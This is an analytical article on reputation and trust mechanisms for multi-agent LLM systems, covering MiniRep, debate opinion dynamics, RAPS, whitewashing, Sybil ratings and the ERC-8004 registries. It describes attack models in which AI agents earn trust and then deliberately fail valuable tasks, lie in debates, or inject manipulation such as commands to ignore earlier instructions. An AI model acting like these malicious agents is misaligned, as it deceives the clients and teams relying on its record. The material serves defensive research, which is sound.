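Anyone who chooses an agent by its reputation score infers that it will probably do well because it did well before, the next task resembles the earlier ones, and the agent is disposed to act as it did then. A good judge can establish how the agent did before, but even a perfect record can't guarantee that the next task is similar or that the agent will behave the same way. A team that combines answers from several agents with good records usually also assumes that the agents are independent sources, which is doubtful if they run on the same model.

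### Tasks of a different kind

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven language models on competition mathematics, programming and labelling the emotions in short texts. The table shows each model's rank.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Emotion labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen-Max | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM | 5 | 3 | 3 |
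| Qwen-Flash | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A client who chose programmers by their mathematics record would pick the two worst programmers of the seven. The rank correlation with programming is −0.29 for mathematics and 0.86 for emotion labelling, so a record in labelling emotions predicts programming better than a record in mathematics does. The ranks come from only 100 tasks of each kind, and the researchers ranked the seven on mathematics before they settled on a rule for recognising equivalent answers, so answer format may explain part of the negative correlation.

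The separate reputation cards that Chishti and colleagues propose would help here, provided the client knows which card applies to the next task.

### Choosing when to behave well

An agent can behave well until its score is high and then exploit the trust it has earned. This is called on-off conduct. Sellers do the same when they cheat their last customers before leaving a market.

Suppose an agent passes 30 tasks and then fails every task after that. Under the Beta rule, its score is 0.97 before the first failure and drops below 0.75 only after ten failures. Under a moving average with a weight of 0.15, the score drops below 0.75 after two. But neither rule lowers the score before the first failure, so a faster rule doesn't help against an agent that saves its one bad act for the most valuable task.

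A pass rate also does not show whether an agent chooses its failures. An agent that fails a random tenth of its tasks and one that deliberately fails the most important tenth would both score about 0.9. Weighting tasks by value would give the second agent a lower score, but only after it had done the damage.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this could affect a team. Ten agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven correctly answer (3, −1). The other three have high reputations but are malicious, and all answer (3, 1). If the team weights votes by reputation, the wrong answer can win. With equal weights inside each group, this happens when

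3 × weight of a malicious agent > 7 × weight of an honest agent

so each malicious agent needs more than 7/3, or about 2.33, times the weight of an honest one.

If the weights are simply Beta scores, this attack is hard. Three malicious agents with scores of 0.97 would outvote seven honest ones only if the honest agents scored below 0.42. The attack is much easier in some systems because they let only the agents with the highest scores vote. If seven agents vote and three of them are malicious, they face only four honest agents and can outvote them if the honest agents score below 0.73.

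### Agents that share a model

Seven agents that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 87% of the time if their errors are independent. If they are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. For real copies, the majority's accuracy falls somewhere in between, since their answers vary from run to run.

Each agent scores about 0.7 in both cases, so the scores don't show the difference. To detect it, a system would have to compare which tasks the agents failed, or have a record of which models they run on.

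MiniRep, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, uses the second method. It limits the total weight of m agents that share a model to

largest weight in the group × [1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)]

Three equal agents therefore count as at most 1.11 agents. In the circle example, this would make an attack by three copies of one model much harder.

The limit can also hurt honest agents. Suppose the seven honest agents share a model, while each of the three malicious agents runs on a different one. The honest agents together count as at most 1.25 agents and the malicious ones as three, so if all the agents had equal scores, the wrong answer would win unless another part of the system caught it. The teams that the researchers describe in detail spread the agents over at least four models, so they don't cover this case.

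MiniRep also assumes accurate information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable in a managed system where a registry can list each agent's model. In an open market, an owner with three copies of one model would gain by registering them as three different models, because their combined limit would rise from 1.11 to 3. The limit also does not account for other causes of shared errors, such as similar training data.

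### How MiniRep checks the current answer

MiniRep is designed for debates, in which agents answer the same question and may revise their answers after reading one another's. It replaces only the final vote.

The system first estimates the quality of each answer. It measures how well the answer agrees with the others, counting copies of one model as a single source. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to recognise correct answers, then estimates the probability that the answer is right. This estimate normally has a weight of 75%, which falls to about 64% if the other agents strongly support an answer that the small model rates as unlikely to be right. A separate detector looks for signs of manipulation, such as false claims that everyone agrees or commands to ignore earlier instructions.

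MiniRep then adjusts the weight that each agent has earned through its record. Ignoring some penalties for past conduct, the formula is

current weight = record weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

Suppose the record gives each malicious agent three times the weight of an honest one, which is enough for the malicious agents to win in the circle example. If their answers have an estimated quality of 0.3 and the honest ones 0.6, the quality term alone reduces the advantage from 3 to 1.22, and the honest majority wins. If the detector blocks an answer, the risk and blocking penalties cut its weight by a factor of more than 100,000, before any adjustment for quality. The detector can flag at most three of the ten agents, which matches the number of malicious agents in the experiments, but an operator wouldn't normally know that number.

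The system next selects seven of the ten agents. Where possible, it includes at least three models and no more than three agents from any one model. The selected agents' weighted votes decide the answer.

MiniRep updates the records only after that. Its short-term quality score gives a new result a weight of 0.30 if it is worse than the old score and 0.08 if it is better, so an agent loses trust faster than it earns it. A flagged agent carries a heavy penalty for at least the next three tasks. To recover faster, it must give a series of acceptable answers.

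The record still has a large effect on the vote. One part of the formula raises the long-term estimate of an agent's correctness to the sixth power, so an agent with an average of 0.70 gets about 2.4 times the weight of one with 0.60. That is enough for three agents at 0.70 to outvote seven at 0.60. MiniRep therefore depends more heavily on its check of the current answer than a system whose weights vary less with the record.

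### The tests against older reputation systems

Zhang and colleagues tested teams of ten agents on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: MATH for mathematics, HumanEval Pro for programming and GoEmotions for emotion labelling. In the attacked runs, three agents in each team were malicious. Four mixes of models, four choices of which agents were malicious and seven kinds of attack gave 112 attack conditions for each dataset. In some attacks, the malicious agents agreed on a wrong answer. In others, they behaved well for 30 tasks before starting to attack, or changed a single arithmetic operation in an honest answer.

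The experiments compared methods for combining the same stored answers. The agents didn't debate before the vote, so the experiments didn't test how to resist persuasion.

The older methods included the Beta rule, EigenTrust and TrueSkill. EigenTrust dates from 2003 and was designed for file-sharing networks, where users rate one another and trusted users' ratings count for more. Because the agents in this experiment don't rate each other, the researchers gave every agent the same table of ratings, taken from the small model's quality estimates. The tables are identical, so it makes no difference whose ratings count for more. The experiment therefore tests a simple running balance of good and bad results, and provides little evidence of how well EigenTrust combines peer ratings.

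TrueSkill, a 2006 rating system for online games, estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every contest. The researchers treated each task as a contest and ranked the agents by the estimated quality of their answers. In their version, an agent's voting weight grows exponentially with its skill, so a lead of 3.5 points gives it 7/3 times the weight of another agent, even though new agents start with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3.

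The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Random seven" gives equal votes to seven agents drawn at random.

| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 |
| Random seven | 56.25 | 43.48 | 78.75 | 56.13 |
| Beta rule | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 |
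| TrueSkill | 51.75 | 48.56 | 77.50 | 71.01 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 |

Without an attack, choosing seven agents by their record did slightly worse than drawing seven at random on both datasets. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much with 100 tasks, but there is no sign that the records helped. One possible reason is that the small model's errors entered the scores. Selecting by record may also have favoured copies of the same strong model, reducing the variety that makes a majority useful. On GoEmotions, however, the Beta rule and TrueSkill beat the plain majority on exact matches by two or three points.

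Records were much more useful under attack. The Beta rule beat the plain majority by about 11 points on MATH and 22 on HumanEval Pro. EigenTrust did even better on HumanEval Pro but did not help on MATH, probably because the version used here gives no earned trust to agents whose average quality estimate is below one half. If most agents fall below that level on hard mathematics, the system chooses among them almost at random. Consistent with this, malicious answers entered EigenTrust's group of seven on about 95% of attacked MATH tasks, the same share as for the random draw.

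MiniRep had the highest accuracy on MATH with and without an attack, and beat every other method in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. It won all 28 conditions in which seven agents ran on strong models and three on weak ones. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, it averaged 35.7%, against 36.0% for the Beta rule. The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 questions, so the 84 wins are much weaker evidence than wins in 84 separate experiments would be.

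Without an attack, the results on the other datasets were mixed. MiniRep was 1.75 points behind the plain majority vote on HumanEval Pro. On GoEmotions, it was slightly ahead on exact matches but two points behind on a measure that gives partial credit. It also used a different rule from the other methods to combine emotion labels, so the effect of reputation on the GoEmotions results can't be separated from the effect of that rule.

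MiniRep's advantage on MATH seems to come mostly from picking better answers in general. It was 11.5 points more accurate than the Beta rule without an attack and 7.6 points more accurate with one. Attacks did MiniRep more harm, turning a right answer into a wrong one on 8.9% of tasks, compared with 5.8% for the Beta rule.

### When trusted agents turned

The clearest test of on-off conduct used HumanEval Pro, in teams of seven strong and three weak agents. The malicious agents worked honestly for 30 tasks and attacked on the remaining 70. TrueSkill's accuracy was 79% when the malicious agents ran on weak models and 51% when they ran on the strongest models. Agents on strong models had presumably earned high scores in the honest period, which gave them more influence when they began attacking.

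The Beta rule was less sensitive and scored between 75% and 80%, depending on which agents turned. MiniRep scored 81% or 82% in every case, against 78% to 81% for the best older method in each. MiniRep's lead is small, and it scored lower, 79%, without an attack, so differences of two or three points may well be chance. Plain majority voting fell from 83% to between 45% and 48%, although seven of the ten agents were honest. Honest agents can write a correct program in many ways, which splits their votes, while votes from attackers that submit identical programs are counted together.

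Checking the current answer detected poor quality more reliably than malicious intent. On MATH, the small model gave a low quality rating to about 98% of the malicious answers and 45% of the rest, some of which were honest mistakes. The detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and 10% on HumanEval Pro. MiniRep doesn't need to identify an agent as malicious if it can detect that the answer is poor.

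The experiments don't compare MiniRep with a version that checks current answers but keeps no records, so we can't tell how much the records contribute.

### Trust during a conversation

If agents discuss a question before they vote, an agent can do harm even when its own vote has little weight. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with a model of opinion change from the social sciences. In each round, every agent updates its opinion by the rule

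new opinion = γ × original belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of the other agents' opinions]

Here γ measures how strongly an agent holds to its original belief, and α measures how strongly it resists other agents. The weights in the average are the agent's trust in each of the others. The researchers report that this simple rule closely matches how groups of language models behave.

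If no agent holds to its original belief (γ = 0) and one agent never changes its opinion (α = 1), all the agents connected to it eventually adopt that opinion. A low reputation only delays this, provided the other agents' trust in it isn't zero.

Lowering trust helps more if the honest agents give some weight to their original beliefs. Abedini and colleagues derive a formula for the stubborn agent's share of the group's final average opinion. The table shows this share for ten agents that all talk to one another, when the honest agents give 80% of their weight to others and 20% to their original beliefs.

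| Trust in the stubborn agent | Its share of the final opinion |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 11% (equal trust in all) | 38% |
| 20% | 50% |

One way to set the trust weights is a warm-up test, in which the agents answer questions with known answers before the real work begins. If the test exposes the stubborn agent and reduces trust in it from 11% to 1%, its share of the final opinion falls from 38% to 13%. But an agent that answers the warm-up questions correctly and later argues for a wrong answer could gain from the test. If its good results raised trust in it to 20%, its share would be half. A warm-up test is therefore a poor defence against on-off conduct, though it works well against agents that are always bad.

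Trust weights can't help if the agents hear from only one source. When nine agents talk only to a central coordinator, a stubborn coordinator's share is 82% under the same assumptions, whatever its reputation. The remaining defences are to make the agents more resistant or to change who talks to whom. But honest agents that hold on to their beliefs also find it harder to agree.

A system can instead judge each message before it judges the agent that sent it. A-Trust, one of the defences that Abedini and colleagues review, estimates a message's credibility from a language model's attention, the internal weights that link different parts of a text. This method can respond to the first bad message from an agent with a perfect record. But judging answers one at a time can be difficult. The small model in MiniRep gave low ratings to 98% of the malicious answers in mathematics but only 31% of the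 malicious programs.

### Direct experience and reports from others

RAPS, the system in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, combines message checks with local reputations. When an agent receives another agent's work, a language model checks it for errors and misuse of tools. The result updates a Beta score that rises with misbehaviour. An agent stops sending work to any other agent whose score reaches 0.7.

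The receiving agent also compares each report from its peers with its own view, then gives the report less weight. This protects it from false accusations but can also exclude honest warnings. If an agent behaved well towards one partner and has just cheated another, the first partner will find the second's report implausible.

The researchers tested the system on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, replacing some agents' instructions with the role of a liar.

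| Team | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 truthful, 1 lying | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 truthful, 2 lying | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 truthful, 3 lying | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 truthful, 5 lying | 53.6% | 86.3% |

The reputation system helps a little when nearly all agents are truthful and a great deal when most are liars. With three liars, it kept the team from failing, but the team's score of 83.0% only matched that of a single agent reasoning step by step.

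These results are only weak evidence that keeping a lasting record helps. The published algorithm starts each query with neutral reputations, and the paper suggests carrying them over between sessions as a future improvement. The version without reputation also lacks the check on each message, so the comparison can't separate the effect of remembering an agent's past conduct from that of checking its latest work.

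The liars also lied consistently. If reputations did carry over between tasks, an agent that alternated between good and bad behavior would be harder to stop. RAPS multiplies old evidence by 0.9 before each update. An agent with a neutral reputation would reach the 0.7 threshold after two bad results, but one with a long clean record would need twelve if no other agent reported it. The researchers acknowledge the opposite weakness during the cold start, when a hostile agent can do harm before anyone isolates it.

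### When a record adds to a check of the answer

A record is most clearly useful when someone has to decide which agent gets a task, and whether it may move money or change a database, before there is a result to check. If the action can't be undone, checking it afterwards may be too late.

Once there is an answer, the value of the record depends on the quality of the check. If an agent has a probability p of doing the task well, and a judge passes good work with probability s and bad work with probability f, the odds that a passed answer is good are

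[p / (1 − p)] × [s / f]

The table applies this to two agents, one whose work has been good 90% of the time and one whose work has been good 60% of the time. The weak judge, from the earlier examples, has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The strong judge has s = 0.99 and f = 0.01.

| Result of the check | Agent at 90% | Agent at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 60% |
| Passed by the weak judge | 96% | 82% |
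| Failed by the weak judge | 56% | 18% |
| Passed by the strong judge | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Failed by the strong judge | 8% | 1% |

With the weak judge, the record helps in deciding what to do with a rejected answer. If the judge rejects the better agent's answer, that answer is still slightly more likely to be good than bad, so a second check is worthwhile. With the strong judge, the two agents' answers should be treated almost the same way, and the record is useful mainly for choosing which agent to hire. A record is therefore most useful for work that is hard to verify, such as legal advice, and least useful for work that a reliable test can check.

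The calculation assumes that p applies to the current task. If the agent at 90% has decided to cheat this time, its answer is almost certainly bad, but the weak judge has a 30% chance of passing it. If the judge does pass it, the client will believe the answer is 96% likely to be good. A dishonest owner has more reason to use up a good reputation on a more valuable task. High-value tasks therefore need a stronger check even when the agent's record is excellent.

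The agent's record and the check on its new work also have to be independent, which they aren't if the same judge produced both. In the earlier example, only 60% of the agent's work is good, but its score settles at 0.81 because the judge is lenient towards it. A client who trusts this score and assumes the judge has its usual error rates will think an answer that passes is 93% likely to be good, when the true figure is 70%. The client has counted the judge's bias twice, once in the score and once in the verdict. A test or a human reviewer with different blind spots would have supplied new evidence.

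## Who is being scored, and who supplies the feedback

The calculations so far assume that a record belongs to a single agent and that its results come from real tasks, but no formula can guarantee either. A score is reliable only if the owner would lose something by abandoning the agent's identity, and if feedback comes from real parties who are independent of one another and of the owner. Within one company's team of agents, the operator controls who joins and who grades. In an open market, anyone can register an agent or post a rating, so two kinds of abuse are possible.

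Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Sybil identities are many accounts that one party runs and presents as independent. An owner can use them to praise its own agent or attack a competitor's.

### Why free names hurt honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick analysed whitewashing in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Each player sees the other's record, but anyone can return under a new name for free. If the group treats newcomers as well as established members, a cheat can escape the consequences by returning with a clean record. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a record, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues.

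Suppose an established agent earns $10 per task and a newcomer only $2, because clients pay little for unproven work. The established agent can make an extra $50 by cheating once. Its owner then registers it under a new name and earns $8 less per task until clients trust that name. Cheating is profitable unless earning that trust takes at least seven tasks, which would cost the owner $56. Honest newcomers would also lose $56 over those seven tasks.

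Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation than making newcomers earn trust. Honest newcomers therefore lose out because names are free, and a better update rule can't prevent that. An entry fee would let clients trust newcomers immediately, but it would shut out people who expect to earn little. Another option is to give each person one name that they can't replace. Cryptography can keep that name from revealing who the person is, but someone still has to check that nobody gets two.

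When new names are free, a score also can't usefully fall below the score new agents start with. If new agents start at 0.5, the owner of an agent at 0.3 gains by registering it again under a new name. DynaTrust starts every agent at full trust, which is reasonable in a team whose operator decides who joins. In an open market, the same rule would reward owners for re-registering after any mistake. Re-registering is easier with software because an owner can move an agent's prompt, tools and memory to the new name and leave only the record behind.

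### When the agent behind a name changes

An agent can also keep its name while its owner changes its model, prompt or tools. A client cares about the old record only as far as it predicts how well the agent will do the next task, and a small change to a prompt may affect performance more than a new model does. The scoring system can carry the old score over, reset it or discount it.

In the earlier example, an agent has 400 passes and 100 failures under the Beta rule, and its owner switches to a model that passes only 40% of tasks. The table compares the three policies. The discount keeps 5% of each count, leaving 20 passes and 5 failures.

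| Policy | Score just after the change | Tasks until the score falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | 0.80 | about 500 |
| Discount | 0.78 | about 24 |
| Reset | 0.50 | already below |

Carrying the score over lets an owner build a reputation with an expensive model and then profit from it with a cheap one. A reset prevents this, but it penalizes owners who improve their agents and lets those with bad records erase them without penalty. Discounting the old score seems the best of the three options, because it keeps that score as a first guess and lets new evidence change it quickly.

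Owners can abuse a discount too. An agent with 100 passes and 400 failures has a score of 0.20. If its owner announces three updates in a row without changing anything, the discounts reduce the record to almost nothing and the score rises to 0.49. The system could prevent this by discounting only records with scores above the starting value.

To apply a reset or a discount, the system has to detect that something changed. Merlini Ferrão (2026), in *On-Chain Input Trust Boundaries for ERC-8004 Agents*, proposes that each agent log a cryptographic fingerprint of its settings whenever it acts. The fingerprint covers the model, its provider, the data sources the agent reads and the limits on calls from other agents. If the owner changes any of these, the fingerprint no longer matches the one from registration. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the prompt, and the agent's own operator writes the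 log. Merlini Ferrão concedes that an agent could log the correct fingerprints for some actions and leave others unlogged.

Another approach is to attach the record to the owner, who can't escape it by changing the software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, is joining a project to build lasting identities that show who is behind an agent. This would make whitewashing harder, as long as owners can't easily create new companies to put behind their agents.

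### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to provide identity and feedback without a central operator. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The first contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries.

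The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's ratings stay attached to it. A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum discussion objected that an agent might not perform the same way under a new owner. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents had changed hands. More than four-fifths of the transfers took place within about a day and a half of launch, when the agents had little reputation to sell. Many of these transfers may have been deliveries from a platform to its customers.

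Any blockchain address can rate an agent in the reputation registry, except addresses belonging to the agent's owner or authorised operators. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". Anyone who wants a score chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the contract returns the average, so there is no single official score.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. This would have prevented feedback from anyone who had never hired the agent, but an owner could still have authorised its own Sybil accounts. The deployed contracts have no such requirement.

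The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, the agent's owner names a validator and sends it the work, and the validator returns a number from 0 to 100. The validator could rerun the job or check a cryptographic proof. The draft also lists "trusted judges", which could include a language model.

### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of which were placeholders.

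| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
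| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for some of these, including 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for agents with no ratings left, so the figures are best read as approximate. It also describes the services in the second row as live, but the researchers checked only whether a valid file declared a service. ASPERN, a company that tracks agents on blockchains, reports on an undated dashboard that it contacted 2,579 agent hosts and only 683 answered. The share of registered agents that a client could hire may be even lower than the table suggests.

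Activity was also highly concentrated. In Liu's sample, ten owners held 51% of the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, and one address had written 66% of the ratings. On BSC, Xiong and colleagues flagged 45 reviewers who together wrote more than 28,000 ratings.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, a payment system for agents. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid another way, but a client can't check this from their ratings.

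### How certain the Sybil flags are

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds, since a new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay transaction fees. If two reviewers' first funds led back to the same account, directly or through intermediaries, the researchers grouped and flagged both. They applied the rule across all three blockchains and ignored funding from smart contracts.

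The rule can flag innocent people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay many customers from one ordinary account, so two strangers who withdrew their first coins from it would look related. A platform might also fund accounts for clients who then give honest ratings. The rule also misses anyone who funds each fake account from a different source.

Behaviour provides stronger evidence for the largest groups. On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract, and each account gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then did nothing else. This looks like the work of a single program, but the main rule would probably miss it because the money came through a contract.

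On Base, the researchers flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that included a proof of payment. They warn that reviewers can put anything in this field, but 669 of the proofs contained a payment code, and every code matched a real transaction, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings refer to real payments. Either some of the flagged reviewers were genuine clients who shared a source of funds, or someone was paying for jobs in order to rate them. It's impossible to tell which from the payment records, because nearly all the money went into a shared account that doesn't show which agent each payment was for.

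The motive behind the flagged ratings is also unclear. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 points on BSC, and hardly changed it on Base. Self-promotion would explain only the Ethereum result. Some of the accounts may belong to automated services that screen agents for risk. Liu cautions that his own flags, which mark concentrated or self-referential ratings, don't prove malice.

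For a reputation score, whether raters are independent matters more than their motives. If one honest screening service posts ratings from 20 accounts, a client should still count them as one opinion. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the number of ratings, even if it overestimates the percentage of deliberate Sybils.

### Why a plain average is fragile

The reputation registry accepts almost any number, up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one new rating can move the average to any target t by taking the value

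(n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has nine ratings averaging 60, a single rating of 360 would raise its average to 90. Having more honest ratings hardly protects against such distortion. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

If the contract limited ratings to between 0 and 100, the agent at 60 would need 27 perfect ratings to reach 90. But most real agents have few ratings and are already fairly close to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that with this limit, the median agent on each blockchain could still reach 90 with one extra rating, and 68% to 88% of agents could do so with five or fewer. They included only labels that seemed to use a 0–100 scale.

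Using the median instead of the average removes the influence of a single extreme rating, so an attacker needs about as many ratings as the agent already has. This isn't much of an obstacle, because the median cost of a rating is less than six cents on all three blockchains. At Base's prices, an attacker could outvote even the agent with 1,552 honest ratings for about $4.

Averages can also mislead without any attack. Reviewers use the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. An agent that gets 90 for quality and 1 (yes) for being reachable has an average of 45.5. In the *ERC-8004* forum discussion, the developers of Assay Protocol describe a service that posts scores from 0 to 1,000. If an agent had nine ratings of 50, one honest score of 800 would raise its average to 125.

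How much damage this does is uncertain. On Base, agents with identifiable payments had earned a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily gain the $0.70, and Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether false ratings had cost clients money. The standard also warns against averaging ratings from unknown reviewers. A careful client would select trusted reviewers first, but the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

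### Recommendations and later changes

Xiong and colleagues would add a standard test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it. They would give each label a fixed unit and range, so that the contract could reject a rating of −155,000. They would also replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values. Finally, they would limit how much one reviewer can contribute; one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

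They also want every rating to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify. If that is impractical at first, the registry should at least show how many ratings have such evidence. Influencing a score should become more expensive as more money depends on it. The registry should also treat reviewers with a common source of funds as one party, and stop anyone who shares an owner's source of funds from rating that owner's agent.

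The researchers sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard, received feedback and revised their paper. They don't say what the feedback was or whether the team plans to adopt any of their recommendations. According to an earlier reply in the *ERC-8004* forum, the standard doesn't require deposits because one mechanism would not suit all the ways people use agents. That is a fair reason to leave the choice open, but many clients will use whatever the registry provides by default.

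The registries have grown since the study. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agents by October 2026. ASPERN counts 941,317, perhaps because it covers more blockchains, but reports that only 22% of them have a readable description.

Validation has made less progress. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry only on test networks, and in May, Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had deployed the identity and reputation contracts on its own blockchain, and said the standard was still a draft. There is no clear sign that the validation registry has since launched on a main network.

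Developers have also proposed extensions. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes a June draft that would let clients request checks from a chosen number of validators run by separate operators. The draft leaves the validation contract unchanged and doesn't specify how to select or penalise validators. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports two more drafts in October, on group decisions and on finding agents. None of these proposals limits who can rate an agent.

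### Making false feedback more expensive

Requiring a payment for each rating would stop the cheapest attacks, but owners can pay their own agents. Suppose an owner uses other accounts to pay its agent $1 for each of 100 invented jobs, through a service that keeps 5% of every payment. The owner gets $95 back, so 100 ratings with genuine proofs of payment cost $5 plus transaction fees. Weighting ratings by the amount paid has the same weakness, because the attacker loses only the service's share. Requiring payment would also exclude feedback on free work.

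A limit on ratings per reviewer would have stopped the account that rated one agent 1,181 times, but not the 80 accounts that each posted ten ratings. A limit per group of accounts funded from the same source would catch both, but only until attackers learned to fund their accounts separately. It would also make customers of the same exchange share one reviewer's influence.

A deposit works like an entry fee that honest agents get back. It discourages whitewashing, because an agent that cheats loses money as well as its reputation. But someone has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and a poor judge makes deposits expensive for honest agents. The weak judge from the earlier examples catches only 70% of bad work, so the deposit has to be at least $72 to deter an agent that could gain $50 by cheating. The judge also fails 10% of good work, so honest agents would sometimes lose that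 deposit.

An honest agent whose work is good 90% of the time would then lose an average of about $6.50 per task to wrongful rejections by the judge and another $5 to its own mistakes. If it earns $10 per task, it would lose money by taking part. With a judge that is right 99% of the time, wrongful rejections would cost it only about 45 cents per task. Deposits therefore suit work that a reliable test can check, and they favour owners with money to lock up.

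### Trusting known parties and capping losses

A client can also ignore ratings from strangers and start with parties it already trusts, whose endorsements can extend that trust to others along a chain. Praise among thousands of fake accounts then has no effect unless someone in the chain vouches for one of them. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* proposes such a system. An agent can endorse another or refuse to rely on it, and the refusal overrides other agents' endorsements only in the decisions of the agent that refused.

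AgentValve turns this kind of trust into a spending limit. Each link between two agents has a capacity in dollars. To pay a provider, a client needs a path of links with enough free capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity along the whole path. Good or neutral feedback frees the reserved capacity, while bad feedback removes it permanently.

Suppose only two links, each with a capacity of $10, connect honest agents to a group of malicious ones. The malicious agents can create thousands of identities and give the links among themselves capacities of $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest client to the group must cross one of the two $10 links, so honest clients can have at most $20 at risk at any time.

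Malicious clients could try to use up honest agents' capacity by leaving bad feedback. AgentValve makes this attack cost money, because clients can gain capacity towards honest providers only by paying them and giving them good feedback. It also limits the length of each path. With a limit of four links, every $1 that attackers pay honest providers lets them destroy at most $3 of capacity among honest agents.

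Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions in 2026 and on artificial workloads. The money at risk stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The mathematics guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that the software follows the design. Authorising a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. That would be minor for a $100 job but a large surcharge for many of the agents on Base, where the median paid agent had received only $0.70 in total.

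The guarantee depends on the honesty of AgentValve's starting agents, which everyone assumes to be trustworthy. A new provider pays one of them for its first link. This payment is the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discuss, and it risks shutting out poorer newcomers in the same way. Someone also has to choose the starting agents, even though the market is supposed to need no central authority.

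Clients also have to recognise bad work. If they rely on a judge that passes 30% of it, they will sometimes free capacity after a malicious agent has cheated them. With $10 payments and $20 of capacity, malicious agents would deliver about 2.9 bad jobs on average before the capacity ran out, costing clients about $29. The cap still seems the most useful of these remedies for large payments, because it limits losses from trusted agents that suddenly cheat as well as from Sybils.

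### What a judge could add

A judge that grades the work itself can provide evidence missing from a stranger's rating. Each verdict could include hashes of the task and the result, proof of payment, and the judge's model and instructions. Clients would then get grades on one scale and could check which piece of work each grade was for. A reviewer with 80 accounts couldn't add 80 grades for the same job.

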